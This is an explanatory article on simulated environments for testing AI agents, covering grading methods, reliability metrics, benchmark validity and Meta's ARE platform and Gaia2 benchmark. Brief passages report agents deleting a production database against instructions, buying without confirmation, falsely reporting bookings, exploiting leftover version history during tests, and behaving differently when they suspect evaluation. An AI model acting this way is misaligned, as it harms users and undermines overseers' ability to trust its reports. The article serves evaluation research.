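# Simulated environments for evaluating AI agents: building synthetic apps and running multi-agent tasks at scale

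## What a simulated environment for AI agents is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software, for example to search a mailbox, change a booking or pay a bill. A simulated environment is a set of imitation software filled with invented people, messages and records. Researchers give the agent a task in this environment and check what it did. Mistakes do no harm because the emails reach nobody and the money is not real, and researchers can restart the same test from the same point. Developers use these environments to compare models and to find faults before customers do.

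### How an agent works

Suppose a user writes, "Forward the plumber's March invoice to Priya." The model receives that sentence along with a list of tools, which are functions it can call, each with a name and a description of its inputs. The model can only produce text, so it outputs a request to run a tool called search_emails with the words "plumber invoice March". A program that connects the model to the tools runs the search and adds the result, message number 212, to the model's input. The model then calls search_contacts to get Priya's address, and forward_email with the message number and the address. After receiving confirmation, it outputs a message to the user that the invoice has been sent.

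This cycle is known as the ReAct loop, after *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which prompted a model to alternate between a written thought, an action and an observation of what the action returned. A thought doesn't change the outside world, but it helps because the model reads it again at the next step, which keeps a plan or correction in view. In a sample of wrong answers to questions that needed facts from several Wikipedia passages, invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of the failures of a model that reasoned without looking anything up, and none of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning, which included repeating the same step, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, and searches that returned nothing useful caused 23%. Each step builds on the last, so an early error can make all the later steps wrong.

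The invoice example illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. An app is a set of tools that share one store of data, so the email tools form one app and the contacts tools another. An app's state is the contents of its store at a given moment. Searching is a read action because it leaves the state unchanged, and forwarding is a write action because it changes the state. The environment consists of the apps, their data and the rules for how they change. A scenario is one test, with a starting state, a task, any events scheduled to happen along the way, and usually a verifier, which is the procedure that decides whether the agent succeeded.

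The scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop. A score always measures the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, and the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold. Orchestration is the wider arrangement of how one or more agents run, divide the work and exchange messages. But *ARE* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's Agents Research Environments, uses "orchestration" for the scaffold itself, which in Meta's case is a ReAct loop with one tool call per step.

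Many developers now connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open-source standard for linking AI applications to outside data and software. A program that offers tools publishes a list of them, and the agent's side sends requests in a fixed format, such as a call to a tool named "search" with the query "otters". According to MCP's July 2026 release post, its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month. That release made the protocol stateless, which means that each request carries everything needed to interpret it and the connection stores nothing between requests. An app behind the protocol may still keep state. If it needs to recognise a returning agent, it can issue a reference that the model passes back with its next call.

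A common standard is useful for testing because a simulated calendar can accept the same requests as a real one. Meta's environments can connect to real apps through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) so that an agent can use the same interface in development, evaluation and deployment.

### Why researchers simulate

Testing agents on real services is difficult partly because the services change. A question about the cheapest flight to Lisbon has a different answer tomorrow, and a website can move its buttons between one model's test and the next. Live services also cost money, limit how many requests a tester can send, and sometimes fail. *C-World* (Xi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites all three problems as reasons for building a substitute. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends freezing the whole environment on the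 day a benchmark, a fixed set of tests with a common scoring method, is released.

Write actions raise a harder problem because some, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases from ordinary use: Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. To measure how often such things happen, a tester has to give the agent many chances to do them.

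The environment must be thoroughly reset between runs. Anthropic found in some of its internal tests that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Leftover cached files or exhausted memory can also make several runs fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. A tester can restore every record in a simulation, but has little control over what earlier runs leave behind on somebody else's live service.

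The drawback of a simulated environment is that someone must invent the world it represents. An imitation office needs staff, customers, old correspondence, prices and policies, all consistent with one another. For example, a person should have the same name in the address book and the calendar. The tools have to reject invalid requests in a believable way. Each task needs a correct outcome, and preferably a worked solution that shows an agent could reach it. The designer also has to show that the invented world resembles the real one closely enough for a score to be meaningful, which is the easiest step to skip.

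### Three ways to grade

A verifier for the invoice task could check that the agent's final answer reports the invoice as sent. It could check the final state of the data for message 212 in the sent folder, addressed to Priya. Or it could compare the agent's tool calls with a list that a person wrote beforehand.

The final answer is enough to grade an agent when the task is to find information, such as the date of a meeting. It is weak evidence of success when the task is to change something. In Anthropic's example, an agent can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

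Checking the actions as well does not always help. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which presents 555 customer-service and sales tasks built at the software company Salesforce, describes a run in which the agent checked out a $15.50 order twice. The reply to the customer passed. The checks on the required tool calls and their order also passed, because the agent had made all the right calls and neither check penalized an extra one. The error showed only in the final state, where the customer's loyalty balance was 310 instead of 155. Across the sixteen systems compared, 650 runs passed the check on the reply but failed the test as a whole.

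Different actions can also lead to the same final state. An agent that adds a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it leaves the same calendar as an agent that was right the first time. Meta's researchers chose to grade the sequence of write actions partly to tell the two apart. The difference hardly matters in a private calendar, but it matters a good deal if the first version of the event sent invitations to thirty guests.

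A check on the final state can miss faults in how the agent behaved. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations, compared the final database with the correct one and also required certain facts in the agent's replies. The paper acknowledged that a run could still pass while breaking a rule, for instance by processing a return that the customer had not confirmed. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) reviewed successful runs on that benchmark with an LLM judge, a language model used to assess text. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27% and 78% of the successes involved a broken policy, a false statement to the customer or a similar fault. The researchers read 131 of these cases themselves and agreed with the judge on about 94%. Their count includes every fault, however slight, so it should not be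 read as a rate of serious harm.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that also work from images, similarly found that many runs whose final data nearly matched the target failed a stricter assessment of side effects, accuracy and instruction-following. Among these near-matching runs, the failure rate was 52% for GPT-5.4 and 48% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

Anthropic advises against verifiers that check every step, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designer did not foresee, and a test that prescribes the route marks them wrong. In its example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. How strictly to check an agent's actions depends on how many correct solutions the task has. Comparing write actions is fair when only one set of changes could satisfy the user. Meta writes its tasks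 to have that property and does not constrain read actions. If a task has several good solutions, it is safer to grade the final state and add explicit prohibitions for whatever the agent must never do along the way.

### One run and many runs

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time. Pass@1 is the chance of success in a single run, averaged over the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep one that passes the tests. Pass^k is the measure for agents that act on people's behalf, because a customer whose refund goes wrong cannot pick a better run.

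If runs are independent, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on every task has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row, which is its pass^5. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest also averages 80%, but its pass^5 is about 54%, the average of 100% and 7.8% (0.6⁵).

| | 80% on every task | 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half |
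|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 99.97% | 99.5% |
| pass^5 | 33% | 54% |

An average score isn't enough to calculate pass^k, which depends on how the failures are spread across tasks, so the tester has to repeat each task. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%, and every pair contains at least one, so pass@2 is 100%. Squaring the success rate would give 64% for pass^2, and subtracting the squared failure rate from 1 would give 96% for pass@2. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against the second shortcut because it consistently underestimates pass@k.

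Real results look more like the uneven agent's than the even one's. The best system on CRM-Agent-Bench, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed an average of 85.5% of the tasks over three rounds and passed 78.2% of them all three times. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have passed only about 63% all three times. Its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, so anyone who can identify those tasks in advance can avoid giving them to the agent.

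Rabanser and colleagues ran fifteen models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency between runs stayed low even in the newest models. Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others.

### Four questions about validity

A score is valid to the degree that it supports the conclusion someone draws from it. For a simulated environment that comes down to four questions, and a good answer to one says little about the others:

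- Is the task sound?
- Is the grading right?
- Does the simulation behave like the real thing?
- Does the agent behave as it would outside a test?

A task is sound if an agent can complete it if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. It passed because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in their tasks and seven had flaws in their grading.

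Grading errors are difficult to spot because a wrong score looks like any other score. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined a public ranking on which a general-purpose scaffold trailed a specialised one by 13 points on airline tasks. The grader ran only when a conversation ended in a recognised way. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped, so only 51% of its runs received a grade, and the system stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs under the benchmark's own rule, the scaffold's score rose from 30% to 43% and the gap closed. However, most of that gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, so the corrected score still partly reflects the weakness that Zhu and colleagues had found in the tasks. On tasks that required a change to the database, the score rose only from 28%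 to 33%.

Careful laboratories make such errors too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected the grading and the tasks and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. In one case, the original grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the answer key had "96.124991…".

Finding out whether a simulation behaves like the real thing requires comparing it with the software and people it imitates. Xi and colleagues did this for tools, using a language model to imitate the responses of live services. Agents ranked in much the same order on the imitation as on the services themselves, with a rank correlation of 0.883, where 1 would mean an identical order. That is decent evidence for using the imitation to choose between models. It is much weaker evidence that the scores themselves match, since every agent could score twenty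 points higher in the simulation without changing the order.

An agent may recognise or suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then act more carefully than it would with a real customer's money. A more realistic environment makes the test harder to recognise but cannot rule this out, and the checks on tasks, grading and tools would not detect the change in behaviour.

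## How Meta's ARE builds an environment from apps, events and a clock

In τ-bench and many other benchmarks, the simulated world doesn't change while the agent decides on its next step, however long that takes. In real life, new emails can arrive while an agent is working. Meta Superintelligence Labs released Agents Research Environments (ARE) in September 2025 as a platform for building worlds that change on their own while an agent is busy. The group used it to build Gaia2, a benchmark set on a simulated smartphone.

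Every ARE simulation has five parts: apps, an environment, events, notifications and a scenario. Events are things that happen in the environment, such as an agent calling a tool or an email arriving. Notifications alert the agent to some of these events.

### From a Python function to a tool

A developer writes an app as a Python class, which bundles some data with the functions that work on it. Decorators turn a function into a tool. A decorator is a line beginning with "@" that sits above a function and changes how the program treats it. A heavily simplified email app could look like this:

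```python
class Emails(App):

    @app_tool()
    @user_tool()
    @event_registered(operation_type=OperationType.WRITE)
    def forward_email(self, email_id: str, recipient: str):
        """Forward an email to another person."""

    @env_tool()
    @event_registered(operation_type=OperationType.WRITE)
    def deliver_email(self, sender: str, content: str):
        """Put a new email in the user's inbox."""
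```

The first two decorators on forward_email let the agent and the user call it. Only the environment can call deliver_email, so a scenario's author uses it to make an email arrive from outside. Some tools are available to the user but not to the agent because they are too sensitive. Meta's *Apps API* documentation lists a fourth type of decorator for functions that load an app's initial data. ARE generates the tool description that the agent receives from the function's name, its inputs and the explanatory text between the triple quotation marks.

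The remaining decorator, event_registered, records each call and marks it as a read or a write. The default is "read", according to Meta's *Events API Reference*. ARE's verifier grades only write actions, so if a developer forgets to mark a tool that deletes emails as a write, the verifier will not check the deletions.

Each app keeps its data in memory and has functions to export its current state, load a saved one and reset it, so researchers can start every run from the same saved state. Developers who need a conventional database can connect one. Apps can also use each other's functions. For example, a document app can open a file from the file system app.

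Every ARE environment includes the apps AgentUserInterface and System. AgentUserInterface carries messages between the agent and the user. The agent has to call a tool to send a message, whereas an ordinary chatbot sends the user everything it writes, so an ARE agent can work silently through twenty steps and report once. The user can also write to the agent during a task, for example to correct the request. System gives the agent the current simulated time and tools for waiting.

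### The queue, the graph and the log

An event in ARE is any action by the agent or any change to an app's data. An agent's tool call runs immediately. Events scheduled for later go into a queue ordered by time. ARE runs each one when it is due, then logs it.

A scenario's author can schedule an event for a fixed time or make it depend on other events. For example, a restaurant might confirm a booking 30 seconds after the scenario starts, and a guest might ask for a vegetarian menu 5 seconds after that. These dependencies form a directed acyclic graph, where arrows link events and no chain of arrows leads back to its start, so two events can't wait for each other forever. An event that depends on several others waits until all of them have finished, and separate branches can run in parallel.

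Some events steer or check the simulation:

- A conditional event tests at intervals whether something is true and triggers further events once it is. A taxi company can then cancel a ride only if the agent has booked one.
- A validation event checks whether the agent has reached a milestone or done something forbidden. It could end the run in failure if the agent has not booked a ride within 30 seconds of the request.
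- An oracle event is an action that the agent ought to take. It serves as the answer key.

During a normal run, ARE skips the oracle events and leaves them to the verifier. Meta's *Source code for are.simulation.environment* contains an "oracle mode", in which ARE carries out these events as if an agent had done so. Without running a model, an author can use this mode to check whether the intended solution works.

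Scenario authors sometimes need to refer to data that doesn't exist yet. For example, a reply must include the ID of the email it answers, but the agent hasn't sent that email when the author writes the scenario. Meta's *Environment API* describes a placeholder for such cases, which ARE replaces during the run with the value the earlier event returned.

According to Meta's *Events*, the log stores each event's result, any error, the relevant times and what the event depended on. ARE's web interface uses these records for debugging. A researcher can return to an earlier point in a run, edit one of the agent's thoughts or tool calls, and rerun the scenario from there. For example, if the agent misread a date and later booked the wrong flight, the researcher could correct the date and rerun the scenario. If the agent then books the right flight, the misreading probably caused the failure, though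 it would take several reruns to be confident.

The environment is deterministic. Given the same starting state and the same seed, which fixes its random choices, it responds to the same actions in the same way. A whole run is still not repeatable, because the agent may choose different actions or take longer to choose them.

### Three levels of notification

An agent learns of changes only through notifications and the results of its own tool calls. A list of tools, called the notification policy, determines which events produce a notification. The Mobile environment, which imitates a smartphone, comes with three policies.

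| Level | Events that produce a notification |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user |
| Medium | The above, plus incoming emails and chat messages, changes to orders, cancelled or completed cab rides, and calendar events that other people add or delete |
| High | The above, plus new products and discount codes, new flats to rent, and progress updates on cab rides |

Notifications wait in a separate queue. The scaffold collects them at the start of each step and adds them to the model's input, which Meta's *Notifications* presents as one option among several. An email that arrives while the model is composing its next action can't interrupt it. The agent that Meta supplies with ARE therefore does one thing at a time, even though ARE's world is asynchronous and changes independently of the agent.

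The policy affects what a scenario measures. At the medium level, which Gaia2 uses, an agent gets an alert about a new email and has to react sensibly. At the low level, the same email arrives without an alert, and the agent has to think to check the inbox. Researchers can therefore use one scenario to study both reaction and initiative, but scores from different levels aren't directly comparable.

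### A clock that runs while the agent thinks

ARE's clock moves in ticks of one second by default, and at each tick ARE runs whatever events are due. This loop runs alongside the agent's program, so the environment doesn't have to wait for the agent to act. A developer can choose longer ticks to make simulated time pass faster. The source code rejects ticks shorter than one second, although an example in the documentation sets them to half a second.

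In Gaia2's default mode, ARE accounts for an agent's thinking time by stopping the clock when it sends a request to the model, measuring how long the response takes to generate, and moving the clock forward by that amount. Meta's researchers chose this method so that a model wouldn't fail a task because of a busy server. When they let the clock run while the model generated a response, commercial models scored lower, largely because the companies that host them limit how many requests a customer can send.

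If the model starts thinking at 12:00:50 and needs 25 seconds, the clock resumes at 12:01:15, and an email scheduled for 12:01:00 arrives before the agent's next tool call runs. ARE also has an "instant" mode, in which every action takes exactly one second. The same tool call would run at 12:00:51, nine seconds before the email. Comparing the two modes shows how many failures come from slowness and how many from poor decisions.

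The default mode removes the time lost to repeated server errors, but scores on tasks with deadlines still depend on the hardware as well as the model. This is because ARE measures response time from the agent's side, and the same model runs faster on better hardware.

When the agent calls one of the waiting tools, ARE stops counting seconds and jumps from one scheduled event to the next. If the agent has asked to wait for a notification, the jumps continue until one appears or the time limit runs out. Skipping the time between events makes it practical to run a scenario in which a colleague replies after three hours, because the researcher doesn't have to wait that long.

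When a waiting agent resumes depends on the notification policy. Suppose that at noon an agent asks to wait up to five minutes for the next notification. A shop adds a new product at 12:00:40, and a friend's email arrives at 12:02:10. At the medium level, ARE adds the product without alerting the agent, then moves the clock to 12:02:10, when the email ends the wait. At the high level, the new product ends the wait at 12:00:40. At the low level, neither event produces a notification, so the agent resumes at 12:05:00 with an unread email in the inbox.

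Meta's *Foundations* states that these jumps let scenarios with events spread over weeks or months run in minutes. The speedup applies to time the agent spends waiting. If the agent keeps opening the inbox to look for a reply, each check requires another call to the model.

### The family streaming password

A two-turn example from the *ARE* paper shows how the parts work together. A turn starts with a message from the user or an event in the environment, and ends when the agent reports back to the user. The clock runs only during turns, so the user can take as long as they like to answer.

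In the first turn, the user wants the agent to ask their mother for the family's streaming password. The request reaches the agent as an event in AgentUserInterface. The agent looks through the user's messages and writes to the mother in Chats, one of the phone's two messaging apps. That tool call changes the state of Chats, and ARE logs it. The agent tells the user it has sent the message. ARE then pauses the environment and checks the agent's actions so far.

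In the second turn, the user tells the agent to pass the password to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent goes back to search Chats, where it had asked the question. During the search, a scheduled event in the queue delivers an email from the mother containing the password. The scaffold adds the notification to the model's input at the next step. The agent stops searching, opens the email, sends the password to the father and tells the user. The verifier then reviews the whole exchange.

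The password was not in Chats, so an agent that ignored the notification could keep searching there until it reached the scenario's limit on steps or time. In a static environment, the scenario's author would have had to put the email in the inbox before the agent began, making the task an ordinary search.

The mother's email is an event that the author wrote in advance, not a reply from a simulated person, so its wording stays the same however politely or clearly the agent asked. ARE therefore checks the first turn before it starts the second. If the agent never contacted the mother, the run ends there and her email is not sent. The check needs the answer key, which is not available for Gaia2's test set. In the test scenarios, ARE starts the next turn whenever the agent reports to the user, even if the agent has gone wrong, and the scripted replies may then make no sense.

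### Mobile and its invented phones

Mobile has 12 apps with a total of 101 tools. Besides email, contacts, a calendar and the messaging apps, it includes a shop, a cab service, a file system, a site with flats to rent and a city guide that gives crime rates by postal code. The apps and rules are always the same, but their contents depend on the "universe", which is everything on one invented person's phone. One universe belongs to a retired French physics professor and another to a professional athlete in China. Gaia2 uses ten of these universes.

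Meta's designers originally thought of a task and then invented the data it needed, which took a lot of work and tended to produce phones with too little data to look used. In the newer approach, which Meta's *Universes* calls "data-first", a language model fills the phone with data, and people then browse it for tasks worth setting. This also makes the tasks harder in a realistic way, since the agent has to find one relevant email among many unrelated ones.

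According to the 2025 paper, the researchers generated the text with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, though the documentation lists Llama 3.1 70B. They took short character descriptions from PersonaHub, a public collection, and had the model expand them to suit the universe's location. These characters became the contact list, and one of them became the phone's owner. The model then wrote conversations of at least ten messages between contacts, and emails that fitted the age, job and personality of the people involved. It filled the calendar a week at a time, summarising each week before writing the next so that events would follow on from one another. For each app, the model first wrote free text and then converted it into the fields the app requires.

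Some of the content on the phone comes from sources other than a model. Each shop has 500 products from a public Amazon dataset. The file system contains Wikipedia data, other public datasets and images. It is the same in all universes, so an agent trained in one has already seen the files in the others.

An average universe has about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of free text, or about 800,000 in structured form with every field labelled, not counting files. Models needed to read only 128,000 tokens at a time to qualify for Meta's tests, so an agent generally has to search the phone rather than read all of it.

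The generator creates contacts first because most other apps mention people. Before writing an email, it retrieves the contact list so that it uses only people who exist. It also checks the names in calendar events against the list and limits cab rides to places that suit the owner's location. If two apps conflict, the more basic one takes precedence, so a contact's details override those in an email. The shop and the file system don't depend on the contacts.

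The researchers acknowledge that this leaves three kinds of inconsistency:

- **Timing.** The times of messages may not fit the calendar. Someone could be chatting at length during what the calendar shows as an exam.
- **Relationships.** Two people may be close friends in one app and barely acquainted in another.
- **Files.** A message may mention a photo that isn't in the file system.

*GAIA2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the platform and its benchmark, gives events that match calendar availability as an example of the data's consistency. Either the timing has improved since 2025 or the two papers mean different things by it.

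These flaws matter less than they might, because the people who write Gaia2's tasks explore the phone first and can avoid contradictions they notice. But an agent may still find one that the task's author missed. If the agent asks the user about it, as a careful assistant might, it sends a message that isn't in the answer key. Such contradictions could also help a model work out that the phone isn't real.

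### Templates make scenarios cheaply

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so ARE also lets developers write templates. In one template from the *ARE* paper, the agent must count the items of a certain kind that the user has received from a certain contact over a certain period. The items can be emails, messages or events, and more may arrive while the agent is counting. With three kinds of item, 50 contacts and four periods, the template would produce 600 scenarios. A short program computes the correct answer to each.

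Templates are useful for trying out an idea before paying people to write scenarios around it. They can also be used to build tasks that are too long for a person to work through and annotate.

The hard part becomes writing the checking program, which has to cover everything that could go wrong across hundreds of cases. If two contacts have the same name, for example, the program has to identify which one the question is about. Even the paper's own sample code leaves gaps. In its task, the agent must schedule a meeting and email a particular person with the subject "intro meeting". The email check looks for the right address among the recipients but does not test the subject line, so it would not catch an agent that wrote the wrong subject or copied the email to everybody in the contact list.

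A more basic weakness is that all 600 questions would have the same form. Real users are vague, change their minds and leave out details they assume the assistant knows. Meta's researchers warn that an agent may do very well on templated scenarios and still struggle with tasks people write. High scores on templates are therefore little more than a reason to try an agent on harder material.

### Connecting ARE to real software

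Meta's *MCPApp* explains how a scenario can mix simulated apps with real services connected through MCP. One example combines ARE's simulated email app with outside services for Wikipedia and running code.

Real services bring back the difficulties of live testing, and ARE can't make them skip ahead three hours when the agent waits. Meta's *Apps* suggests storing some kinds of real data inside the simulation. For example, a weather app can fetch a real forecast once and use it in every later run. This works well for information the agent only reads, but less well for a service that has to respond to the agent's actions, because the developer would need to imitate the responses too.

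In the other direction, Meta's *MCP Server* describes how to make an ARE app or a complete scenario available to outside agents such as Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cursor. Researchers can then test a finished product with its own scaffold, instead of a bare model in Meta's scaffold. They need to be careful because the server also provides the current state of every app so that people can monitor a test. If the outside program passes that information to the agent, the agent can see the phone's contents without using the search tools.

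### Other benchmarks inside ARE

Meta's researchers rebuilt several existing benchmarks in ARE to test whether their design was general enough. The 2025 paper describes the τ-bench version, in which the airline's database and functions became a single app and a language model played the customer. The researchers converted τ-bench's list of correct actions into oracle events. A conditional event stopped the simulation when the customer ended the conversation or the agent transferred it to a human, and validation events applied τ-bench's original grading rules.

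They also rebuilt the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. Froger and colleagues add three more benchmarks to the list: τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench; GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants and the predecessor of Gaia2; and Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending machine business.

This is good evidence that apps and events can describe many kinds of test, but it does not make the tests any better. A copy that keeps τ-bench's grading rules should also keep the flaw that lets an agent pass some airline tasks by doing nothing. Froger and colleagues write that a new environment, such as one for customer support, requires only a definition of its tools. That covers the software, but someone still has to supply the data, the tasks and the correct answers.

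### What ARE did not support or release

SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in real software projects, was harder to support in ARE. It runs each task in a container, a sealed package with its own files and programs, whereas ARE's apps are Python objects in the memory of a single program. Meta's researchers said in 2025 that benchmarks like this would need additional features.

Meta also did not release the annotation interface used to write Gaia2's scenarios. Annotators use it to draw the event graph, with a box for each request, correct action and outside event, and it flags mistakes such as a box with no arrow leading to it or contradictory times. The researchers estimate that it made annotation about five times faster. Other groups can still write scenarios as Python files.

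The 2025 release also left out the version of the scaffold that can execute code. The standard agent makes one tool call per step, so updating 40 contacts takes at least 40 steps. An agent that writes programs could do it with one short loop, but such programs are awkward to run in a simulation. If the program calls ARE's waiting tool halfway through the loop, ARE has to suspend it and later resume it at the same line. If it reads the time from Python, it gets the real time unless someone has linked Python's clock to the simulated one. Meta's researchers found in internal experiments that code-writing agents used resources efficiently enough to justify the extra engineering.

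The rest of the platform is open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it with few conditions. Meta's Python package was at version 1.2.0 in June 2026. It can run individual scenarios or the whole of Gaia2, and its optional web interface lets a researcher chat with an agent or follow a scenario's event graph.

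## What Gaia2 measured on a simulated smartphone

Gaia2 tests whether an agent can act as a personal assistant on one of Mobile's simulated phones. The original GAIA, from 2023, only required agents to look things up on the web and in files, and by 2025 the best agents were close to solving even its hardest questions. Hugging Face's *Gaia2 and ARE* (2025), a launch post from the company that hosts the dataset, describes Gaia2 as "read-and-write", meaning that agents also have to change things on the phone, where deadlines pass and tools sometimes fail. The tasks need no expert knowledge, so people should in principle be able to score 100%.

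### Five groups of scenarios and two sets of variants

Human annotators wrote 800 scenarios across ten phones, 160 for each of five abilities.

| Group | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Carry out many write actions, sometimes in a fixed order | Make every contact aged 24 or younger one year older |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps into one answer | Find the city where most of the user's friends live |
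| Ambiguity | Do the clear parts and report what is unclear or impossible | Book yoga at 6 pm on six days running and ask about any conflicts |
| Adaptability | Revise a plan when circumstances change | Rebook a flat viewing if the friend suggests another time or property |
| Time | Act at the right moment | Order a cab if no colleague replies within three minutes |

The annotators tried to make each scenario hard in only one respect, so that a low score would indicate a particular weakness. Scores do this only roughly, because most tasks need several abilities. For example, an agent that messages the wrong colleagues fails the cab task before timing matters. Froger and colleagues also tried designing tasks that combined three or more abilities, but dropped the idea because the tasks felt unnatural.

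The rules for writing scenarios limit what some groups of scenarios measure. In Ambiguity scenarios, the user asks the agent to report problems, because people differ in how often they want an assistant to check with them. In one case, several chats have the title "Catch-up and Startup Updates", and the agent has to finish the rest of the task and report that it can't tell which chat the user means. The scenario ends before the user replies. The group therefore tests whether an agent notices a problem when told to look for one, which is probably easier than deciding unprompted when to interrupt somebody.

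In every adaptability scenario, the agent does the first part of the task and reports to the user. This triggers an event, such as a friend's reply or a cancelled order, and the agent responds to it. In the request, the user says what the agent may change if this happens, but doesn't spell out the steps. The scenarios also include similar events meant to mislead the agent.

Time scenarios last five minutes at most. Some actions depend on the clock, such as deleting new emails once a minute for four minutes. Others depend on an event, such as buying red running shoes as soon as the shop has them in size 6 for under $100.

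Meta's researchers selected 160 of the 800 scenarios as a cheaper test called Gaia2-mini, then made two variants of each, 320 in total. In the Noise variants, tools fail at random or change their descriptions, and irrelevant events keep arriving. In the Agent2Agent variants, the main agent has to go through other agents to use the apps. The correct write actions stay the same, so the variants needed no new answer keys.

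The overall score is the plain average of the seven groups' scores, so the 160 scenarios in Gaia2-mini count in their original form and again in both sets of variants.

### Four annotators and a check against models

Writing an answer key for a crowded phone is error-prone. If the task is to delete every contact who hasn't sent the user a message in the past month, and ten or more contacts qualify, an annotator can easily miss one. Four people therefore worked on each scenario, as *ARE* describes:

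1. Annotator A wrote the request and the correct actions.
2. Annotator B solved the request without seeing A's solution, and could reword it if it was ambiguous.
3. Annotator C did the same without seeing either earlier solution.
4. Annotator D compared the three solutions. If they disagreed, D rejected the scenario or made the request more specific.

Gaia2's verifier requires each task to have a single solution, and agreement between three people working separately is good evidence that it does. The process also makes requests more precise each time somebody finds an ambiguity, so the final versions are probably clearer than the requests people type into their phones.

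The researchers then checked how often models solved each scenario. A success rate of 100% suggested that the scenario was too easy, while 0% suggested that it was badly specified or impossible. This check found several broken scenarios that the annotators had missed. The researchers also used internal agents to calibrate the difficulty of new scenarios, since tasks that people find hard are not always hard for models.

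Filtering tasks by model success affects what the score means. Suppose annotators write 1,000 tasks, and the screening agents always solve 300 of them. A new agent that solves 600 of the 1,000, including those 300, would score 60% on the full set, but 43% (300 out of 700) if the researchers drop the 300 easy tasks. A Gaia2 score is therefore probably lower than the share of everyday phone tasks an agent can do, and is not an estimate of that share.

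Dropping tasks that no model solves would have the opposite effect if some of them were valid but very hard. Having a person reread those scenarios first avoids this, and *ARE* presents a 0% success rate as a way to find errors. But the paper does not say how many scenarios the review removed, so the size of either effect is unknown. Screening can also put the agents used for it at a slight disadvantage, because it favours tasks they happened to fail. Comparisons between other models are affected much less, since they all face the same tasks.

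*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a later paper on running many benchmarks in one framework, provides a partial check on the answer keys. It reports that the reference solutions to all 800 scenarios pass Gaia2's verifier, so an agent can pass every scenario by doing what the scenario's author intended. Only the human checks address whether the author understood the request as a user would have meant it.

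### How the verifier compares actions

A simplified version of the cab task shows how the verifier works. The user writes: "Ask Ana and Tom on Chats who is ordering the cab. If neither replies within three minutes, order a default cab from the office and let me know." The answer key has four write actions: a message to Ana, a message to Tom, a cab order 180 seconds after the messages, and a report to the user. The agent messages Ana at 10:00:20 and Tom at 10:00:32, and nobody replies.

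1. **Count the tools.** The verifier counts how often each write tool appears in the agent's log and in the answer key. The agent must have sent exactly two Chats messages, ordered one cab and reported once. If it also sent Tom a reminder, it fails here.
2. **Sort the answer key.** The verifier arranges the correct actions so that each comes after those it depends on. The messages come first, then the cab, then the report.
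3. **Compare the details.** For each correct action, the verifier looks for an action by the agent that used the same tool and that it has not already matched. Some inputs, such as IDs, must be identical. For text, an LLM judge sees the user's request and both versions, and decides whether they are equivalent. "Is one of you booking the cab?" should pass.
4. **Check the order.** The agent may message Tom before Ana, because neither message depends on the other. It may not order the cab before it has sent both.
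5. **Check the timing.** The cab order may be up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. It must come between 175 and 205 seconds after the second message, which means between 10:03:27 and 10:03:57.

The agent passes if the verifier finds a match for every correct action. There is no partial credit, so three correct actions out of four count as a failure.

The timing check applies only where the answer key specifies a delay of more than one second. Annotators assign a two-second delay to actions that should happen "immediately", so the agent has up to 27 seconds to perform them.

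This is a tight limit for a model that thinks for a long time. An agent that waits until 10:03:32 passes if it then produces the cab order in 6 seconds. If it takes 40 seconds, the order goes through at 10:04:12 and the run fails, even though the agent chose the right cab. The agent could compensate by ending its wait early, but it would have to predict its own delay.

### Why an equally good action can fail

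An agent that asked Ana the same question through Messages, the phone's other messaging app, would fail the first step, because the verifier cannot detect when two tools achieve the same thing.

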